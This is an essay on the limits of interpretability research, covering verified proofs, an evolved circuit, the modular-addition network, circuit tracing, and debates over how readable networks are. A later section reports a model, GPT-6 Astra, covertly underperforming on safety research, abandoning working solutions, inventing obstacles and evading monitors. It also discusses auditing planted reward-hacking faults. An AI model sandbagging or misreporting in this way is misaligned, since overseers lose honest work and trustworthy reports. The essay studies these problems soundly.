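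De Millo and colleagues were right that people may not understand a program even when it has been verified. Mathematicians discuss a proof, simplify it and connect it to other ideas, but De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would do this with thousands of lines of routine deductions. They quote Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians, who held that a person who has only checked each step of a proof has not understood it. Klein says the seL4 proof was too large for anyone on the team to keep fully in their head. Someone who knows only that the proof is correct knows that the code matches its specification, but not how the code works or whether the specification is right. The team did learn a great deal about the kernel by writing the proof, since they had to find more than 150 facts that stay true whatever the kernel does, but an AI can now write such a proof instead.

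In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but no readable paper. Two organisations confirmed the proof the next day, while mathematicians were still trying to understand it. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a mathematician says he believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself.

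A readable version of a proof may also differ from the one the computer checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the version written in mathematical prose. Someone could fully understand the prose and still not know why the checked proof works. Similarly, a clear explanation of a neural network can misdescribe how the network works.

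These proofs are also evidence of how well people understand code that AI writes for them. Alpöge said he suspected that most of his proof was unnecessary, so even the person who released it didn't know which parts it needed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises people to run several tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with such code, and in many cases nobody had yet done these tests systematically. Invent with Python (2025) applies Naur's ideas to "vibe coding", in which people who can't program have a language model write software for them. If Naur is right, no human has the theory of such a program, however readable its code.

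### A circuit that nobody designed

AI-written code, unlike a network's weights, is at least in a language people can read, because models learned to write it from human examples. The training process that produces the weights rewards only good results. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an electronic circuit produced in a similar way.

Thompson used artificial evolution to configure 100 logic cells in the corner of a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one without a clock, although the tones' cycles lasted around 100,000 times longer than a cell takes to respond. A computer started with 50 random 1,800-bit settings, tested each one on the real chip, and bred the next generation from the better ones, with a few random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly.

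To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and watched the output. Only 32 of the 100 were needed. Several of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit less reliable. One was crucial even though no other part of the circuit received the result it computed. The circuit also began to make mistakes outside the temperature range in which it had evolved, and its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

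Engineers later explained much of how the circuit works. While the input is high, the whole circuit is still. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output correctly reflects how long the input had been high. They worked out how most of the circuit turns slight differences in some rapid oscillations into a steady output. They also found that the unconnected cells lie next to important signal paths and affect the timing of the signals. But they could not find what measures time while the circuit is still. The effect disappeared in simulations and in a copy built from separate chips, so they guessed that it came from an unknown stray capacitance, a tiny store of electric charge. Even so, they showed that the circuit was very unlikely to fail after working normally for a long time, because every high input resets it to the same state.

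Trained networks have nothing like the stray capacitance in Thompson's circuit. Apart from small rounding differences, a network behaves the same on any chip, and a simulation leaves nothing out. The circuit's most mysterious part is therefore a poor guide to whether networks can be understood. The rest is more relevant, and engineers explained most of it, but the circuit had only 32 working cells, while a network can have billions of weights.

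### Taking the labels off

Software might seem easier to understand than neural networks only because programmers label its parts. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, makes this argument about models of logic and probability. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The mathematics of the diagram doesn't use these words, so if we replaced them with random strings, it could just as well be about sleep. Labelling part of a model "tree" is likewise no evidence that the part represents trees. Wentworth argues that interpretability means working out what a system's parts correspond to in the world, and that this is as hard for an unlabelled probability model as for a neural network.

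People can often understand software without its programmers' comments and names. Compilers usually discard the comments and most of the names when they translate a program into machine code. Security researchers still routinely work out from machine code alone what malicious programs do, though deliberate obfuscation makes this much harder. In 2010, they discovered this way that a program called Stuxnet sabotaged industrial equipment by changing the speed of its motors. They could do this partly because machine code keeps much of the structure that programmers gave the software, such as its division into routines and its requests to the operating system.

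Critics of Wentworth's argument also replied that people can trace a program's decisions step by step, but people can trace every multiplication in a network too. Tracing is useful when the steps mean something, such as "if the account is overdrawn, charge a fee", and much less useful in an automatically generated program with a billion unlabelled steps. A better reply, from the comments on Wentworth's post, is that discovering that a network runs a known method of inference on an enormous probability model would be huge progress, even if researchers couldn't interpret the model's parts. Anyone who builds such a model directly knows the method from the start. Wentworth is right that labels prove little, but knowing the algorithm is a real advantage, and researchers usually don't know it for a trained network.

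### Designed, patched or evolved?

Trained networks are probably more like Thompson's circuit than like ordinary software. In both cases, an automatic process kept the changes that improved a score, and nobody made it divide the work into modules. The information stored in large networks is more like the French railway's payroll, which has thousands of arbitrary details.

Researchers could test this comparison by producing four versions of the same program: modular code, code that many people have patched in a hurry, a product of artificial evolution and a trained network. They would convert all four into unlabelled tables of weights, which is already possible for simple programs, and give them to analysts who didn't know which was which. They could then measure Naur's three abilities by asking the analysts to say what each part does for the task, explain why it is needed, and change the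 program to meet a new demand without breaking anything else.

If they did as well on the trained network as on the modular code, it would matter little that nobody had designed the network. If they did as badly as on the evolved program, engineers could try training networks with restrictions on how their parts interact, as OpenAI did with its weight-sparse models. The test would have to include large, messy tasks, such as running a payroll with thousands of exceptions, because De Millo and colleagues warned that success with small, tidy algorithms doesn't carry over to the software that businesses use.

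## How much of neural networks has been understood so far?

Sceptics can argue from the field's record, as Hendrycks and Hiscott did, without a theorem or a comparison with brains or software. Researchers have worked for years to explain neural networks, but nobody can yet explain how a leading language model works. If so much effort has produced so little, perhaps we shouldn't expect much from more of it.

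The age of the field depends on where we start counting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces it back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and others studied what the units of small networks learn. Researchers began inspecting modern image networks in about 2014 and trying to explain them as circuits in 2020. They first found millions of features in commercial language models in 2024.

### A network that adds by turning a clock hand

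The network that learned clock arithmetic is one of the best-explained trained networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112, and to subtract 113 from any total of 113 or more. It had the same basic design as a language model, but only one layer and a little over 200,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

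The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and finds the answer whose angle matches the total. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

The network never handles an angle directly. It stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

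cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 9 and 5, these give

cos(a + b) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
sin(a + b) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

The network then scores every possible answer c:

score = cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

The answer 2, at 60 degrees, scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1, the highest possible score. The answers 1 and 3 each score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

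On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring answers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five clocks at once. Their hands make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns as the number goes from 0 to 113. If we count the clocks equally, the scores add up as follows:

| Answer | 14 turns | 35 turns | 41 turns | 42 turns | 52 turns | Total |
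|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Wrong by 8 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

An answer that is off by 8 scores almost as high as the correct one on the 14-turn clock, but much lower once the network adds up the scores from all five clocks.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they removed everything except these five frequencies from its outputs, its error fell by 70%, so the rest had been making the outputs slightly worse. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the error. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

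The explanation also accounts for a sudden improvement during training. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through them, but did badly on new pairs until around pass 10,000. In between, training was gradually building the trigonometric circuit alongside the memorised answers, although this couldn't be seen from the network's answers alone. The improvement came when the training method's penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

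This explanation is about as good as any we have of a trained network, but it took a lot of manual work, on a task that a single circuit can do. It also applies to only some other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a network that does the sums with pictures of numbers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same task.

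### Multiplication in the wrong units

Networks can also learn to multiply on a clock face. For a while researchers thought they did this in a much messier way than addition, because the Fourier transform that had worked for addition showed every frequency instead of a handful. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the apparent messiness came from the choice of transform.

The trick is to write each number as a power. On a clock with seven hours, the powers of 3 are:

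| Power | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Using exponents turns multiplication into addition. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5, and the table gives 3⁵ = 5. This is right because 2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 more than 7. With the version of the Fourier transform that matches these exponents, the network's weights also use only a few frequencies. Its algorithm is the one for addition with an extra step.

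Before 2026, a sceptic could have listed multiplication among the field's failures, with respectable-looking evidence, even though the network could have been understood all along. Nobody knows how many of the other failures are like this one. For language models, unlike for multiplication, no branch of mathematics suggests the right units.

### Four letters and 70 billion weights

The most instructive early failure on a large model came from Google DeepMind. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. It covered only how the model produces the right letter once it has worked out which answer to a multiple-choice question is right.

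Their tools, developed on much smaller models, worked well enough on Chinchilla. The team found a small set of components that largely determined which letter the model chose. Some were attention heads, parts of the network that move information from one place in the text to another, and these picked out the letter of the correct option. The team proposed that the heads identify an option at least partly by its position in the list, such as "third item". For ordinary questions labelled A to D, a greatly simplified version of the heads worked as well as the original.

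The explanation held up less well when the researchers used random letters as labels instead of A to D. It then accounted for only part of what the heads did. So a team of specialists with full access to the model had partly explained one step of one skill.

This failure resembles the one in the exclusive-or network, where "both inputs are on" was a good label for the second hidden unit until someone tried the inputs 2 and 0. The failure shows that the explanation was incomplete and gives some idea of how to improve it. But a language model has many more formats to check than a small network does, because people can put a question to it in endless ways.

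### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Two years later, Anthropic had tools that could follow several steps at once. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method, which *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail, works roughly like this:

1. Researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the model's hidden units with 30 million features, few of which are active at once.
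2. For a single prompt, they put the imitation in place of the hidden units. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where it takes information from, and add a correction wherever the imitation is wrong.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is a graph, which they prune to its most important parts.
4. They look at the texts that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group features with related labels.
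5. They suppress or strengthen these groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The other was a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that the model had also memorised the answer.

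The researchers then tested the longer route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on features for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain if the state played no part in the computation.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is rough and subjective, and they chose the prompts themselves, so it isn't a success rate for prompts in general. They say that even in the successful cases they found only a small part of what the model was doing. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to some tokens rather than others.

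They report that the most consistent finding was complexity. A faithful account of even a simple answer apparently needs "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", and people made the tidy diagrams by simplifying these graphs by hand. This supports the sceptics who doubt that networks have short explanations. But much of the graph is uninteresting. In a prompt about addition, for instance, many features represent only the fact that the text is about numbers. If most of the complexity is of this kind, a person could leave out a lot of it without missing anything important.

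In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for models with public weights. Other researchers can now check whether a quarter is typical, though not on Anthropic's own models.

### Ninety per cent, or less than a hundredth of one per cent

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual units in modern language models have one recognisable function. If so, researchers could study the units directly, without first using a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate overlapping features.

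Cammarata had helped to establish the opposite view. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's units interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In 2026, he did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. Counting each unit's positive and negative activations separately, he estimated that about 90% had one main function and another 7% had two related ones, leaving 2 to 4% unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

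Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says he now thinks a well-known unit in the network that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share. The unit had looked like proof that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. At least 99% of the units in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

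Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. He describes a unit that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone could count that as one job that grew or as three jobs. People are also good at finding themes, even in random directions, as the experiment on BERT showed, so a score of 90% is impressive only if random directions in the same model score much lower.

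Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, thought the work was interesting but didn't change the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

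Cammarata's estimate of 90% and Hilton's of 0.01% can both be reasonable, because Cammarata counted the parts that have a label, while Hilton was talking about how the whole model works. To understand the whole model, someone would still have to explain how the labelled parts combine.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), switched off the less active units for each token and measured how many a model had to keep for its error to rise by no more than 2.9%. That limit came from Goodfire's follow-up paper, by Curt Tigges and colleagues, where one model's error rose by 2.9% when it kept only the most active 320 of 4,096 units in the parts of each layer that the paper tested.

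Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their units. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has around 1.3 million units, so it still needed nearly 290,000 to predict a single token, about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every unit had a clear label, a list of 290,000 labels would not be an explanation. Cammarata accepts that we don't yet know how much combinations of units matter.

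### A fault without a known cause

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report on a real fault in GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models in the world. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it was helping with safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

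OpenAI established that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results, and that it was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, and its automatic monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

For a sceptic, this failure is stronger evidence than Chinchilla. A developer with complete access to its own model knew what was wrong and roughly when it had appeared, but still could not say what caused it. One investigation can fail for many reasons, and someone may still find the cause, so this isn't a fair test of interpretability in general. But people who hope to understand AI for safety want answers to questions like this one, and the field's best results so far are on questions that researchers picked because they looked answerable.

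### Explanations written by AI

Lindsey and colleagues say a trained researcher needs an hour or two to get a clear overall picture from the graph for one prompt. At two hours each, a million prompts would take one person about a thousand working years. Any detailed account of a large model will therefore need AI to do most of the analysis.

AI already does much of the labelling. The usual check is whether another model, given only the label, can predict how active the unit or feature will be on new text. This check is quick and takes little compute, but features from untrained networks get similar scores, so a high score proves little.

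Automatic tools can also make a network look messier than it is. One of Cammarata's tools reported that a unit for the Titanic had several unrelated jobs. On closer inspection, the unit was often detecting that the word "boat" was coming next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the text before each token.

A much better check is to plant a fault in a model and see whether investigators find it. Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. When researchers asked the model for the best ingredient to put in a soup, its answer was "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found features for these biases that were active in every conversation, including those unrelated to chocolate. When they suppressed these features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

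Planted faults also let researchers compare investigators. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described an exercise in which several teams worked out what was wrong with a model that colleagues had tampered with, some of them using interpretability tools. AI agents did less well at a similar task. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a single agent found the root of the problem in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Those agents used models that are now well out of date, so newer agents may do better. But a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, because it has a single, deliberate cause.

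Suppose AI investigators became reliable, but their explanations were too long or strange for people to follow. An engineer could still test an explanation by checking its predictions about new inputs and about changes to the network. If the predictions kept proving correct, the engineer could rely on the explanation to predict and prevent failures. Arguably, the AI investigators would then understand the network and people would not.

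A more practical worry is that the investigating model might not be trustworthy. Interpretability is safety research, which GPT-6 Astra sometimes did badly without saying so. A model like that could report finding nothing, and a person who couldn't follow its reasoning would have trouble telling whether the failure was honest. Planted faults help here too, as long as the model can't tell which ones are planted.

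### What researchers now expect

In 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years, something like an MRI scan for AI would be able to find a wide range of faults in even very advanced models. His main worry was that AI would advance faster than interpretability.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had become more doubtful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues said they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, partly because they found progress disappointing. They now start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and use whatever method works best, even if it explains little. This change is understandable, given that a simple probe beat a sparse autoencoder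 in their work on harmful prompts.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse models, replied that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao thinks full understanding is still worth pursuing and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits. He compares pursuing full understanding to using a debugger on a program instead of adding print statements, which each reveal a little and may mislead. A debugger can show programmers several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that understanding matters most when researchers can't settle a question by observing a model's behaviour, for example whether it is hiding its aims.

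These positions conflict less than they seem to. The DeepMind team was deciding where a few dozen people could do the most good in the next few years, and its decision is compatible with Gao's view that complete explanations exist and that someone should look for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts the pragmatic and ambitious approaches among six reasonable research programmes, which also include studying how models develop during training and getting models to interpret themselves. It also warns of a widening "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

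### How strong is the argument from the record?

The record shows that networks are hard to understand. The only nearly complete explanations are of networks that do tiny tasks, and every explanation of a large model covers a small part of it. But most of the methods are only a few years old, and each has revealed things that earlier ones could not, so the record is not a long run of failures at one task. People also considered networks hopeless black boxes before anyone had looked hard. Amodei recalls that this was the conventional wisdom for decades, until researchers showed how an image network's car detector checks for wheels below the body of the car.

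The low percentages so far are also weaker evidence than they seem that neural networks can't be understood. Amodei estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had found 30 million features in a model that might contain a billion, or 3%. Five doublings would take that to 96%. Hilton's 0.01% would need a little over thirteen doublings to reach 100%. The growth rate matters most, but nobody has measured it because researchers don't agree on what to count.

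Models also keep changing. By the time Anthropic published its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, newer models had appeared, and today's are far more capable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) calls it a basic premise of the field that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, and says that efforts to understand language models would otherwise be practically doomed. That is too strong, since people could still study one important model for its own sake. But if little of what they learn applies to newer models, researchers will always be explaining outdated ones. The evidence on whether models share circuits is mixed. Small and large Pythia models seem to complete sentences about Juana and Kristi in the same way, but GPT-2 models mostly do it differently.

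The record is a much better guide to the near future than to what is possible. It would be surprising if anyone fully understood the leading models of 2027 while they were still in use, and Anthropic's goal for that year looks out of reach on present evidence. The record doesn't support the same confidence about 2050. Even the short-term forecast is very uncertain. Cammarata wants AI agents to run huge numbers of interpretability experiments, and if they do it well, the pace of past work by hand will no longer be a useful guide.

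Several results should change a sceptic's mind. The most impressive would be to find the cause of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour inside the network, predict exactly which change would remove it, and show that the change works without damaging the model's other abilities. Another would be a nearly complete explanation of a useful language model, even a small one, if the explanation still held after the kind of format change that made the Chinchilla explanation fail. A third would be a rise in circuit tracing's success rate from about a quarter to nine in ten on a newer model, with other people choosing the prompts and the researchers stating their predictions in advance.

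Better labels without better predictions would be evidence against optimism. If 99% of a model's units had clear labels, but people who had read them were no better at predicting its mistakes than people who had only talked to it, the labels would not be describing what matters. Researchers could run a similar test by planting faults in a model and comparing how well two groups of AI agents find them, one with full access to the model's weights and activations and one that can only ask it questions. If the group with full access did no better after several years of improvement in both the agents and the tools, the failure would be hard to blame on the field's youth.
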